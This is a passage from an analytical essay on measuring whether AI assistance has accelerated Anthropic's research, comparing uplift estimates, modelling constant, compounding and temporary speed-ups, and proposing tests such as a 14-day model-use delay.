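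METR studied a different company, so these figures don't refute its findings. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and an assistant can be useful without handling long tasks alone. For example, a researcher's day might consist of 16-minute tasks, 80 percent of which an AI can complete. If checking each result takes two minutes and the researcher redoes the failures by hand, the average task takes 5.2 minutes instead of 16, an uplift of about 3.

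An uplift of 10 is harder to reconcile with that success rate. If people redo a fifth of the work by hand, they can't become more than five times as fast, even if checking takes no time. They could redo less by giving AI shorter tasks, on which it fails less often, or by letting it retry the ones it fails. Anthropic's internal models may also be more reliable than the ones in OpenAI's figures. Unless one of these applies, Naam's evidence points to an uplift well below Cotra's, and to an overall acceleration nearer the bottom of METR's range.

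The AI Futures forecasts would still hold with a lower uplift today if the uplift is growing quickly, so the slow growth Naam found from June to October counts against them more than the 16 minutes does. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI changed its method during it. OpenAI's researchers may also have moved on to harder tasks.

### Constant, compounding or temporary

If Anthropic did double its pace, the new speed could persist, increase further or fade. The table shows how much progress each case would bring after October 2026, measured in years at the old rate. In the compounding case, the pace doubles again within a year, and in the temporary case, it falls back to its old level within a year.

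| Months after October 2026 | Constant | Compounding | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

After three months, the three cases are too close to tell apart. Even after a year, the compounding and temporary cases would lie near opposite ends of an interval as wide as METR's, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Any claim in early 2027 that the acceleration has compounded or ended will therefore probably be based on noise.

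An S-curve that will level off is just as hard to recognise early. If a quantity starts out doubling every four months and has a ceiling of 100 times its starting value, it grows to 7.5 times that value after a year, compared with 8 times for an exponential. After two years the gap is obvious, at 39 times against 64. METR's tasks make an S-curve harder to detect because they can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is where the curves would begin to separate.

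Other quantities should change before the index does. In a compounding speed-up, the amount of research that AI contributes keeps growing faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and each new model shortens the wait for the one after it. A constant speed-up also needs a growing labour uplift, because improvements get harder to find, but the time between equal improvements stays the same. If the speed-up was temporary, the uplift may keep rising while improvements arrive further and further apart. An uplift that grows from 10 to 20 is therefore compatible with all three, so an analyst has to compare it with how quickly improvements arrive.

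Another test is whether other companies' progress has also sped up. OpenAI and Google use AI heavily in their own research too, so if AI is the cause, their internal models should show a similar speedup within a few months of Anthropic's. If only Anthropic's progress sped up, and it slows once the company leads the field, the better explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.

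Anthropic has made its own record harder to interpret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to work on security and alignment first. That is more than a tenth of a year, enough to flatten the index in 2027 even if research continues at full speed. Anyone interpreting a slowdown that year will need to know the original schedule, which only Anthropic has.

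The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. That rule could show what AI contributes, because when researchers receive the new model no longer depends on when they are ready for it. If the new model makes them much faster than the previous one did, their output should jump on the fifteenth day, while hiring, data and chip supply stay almost the same. Anthropic would have to count finished and tested improvements instead of lines of code, and check that nobody had saved up work during the wait.
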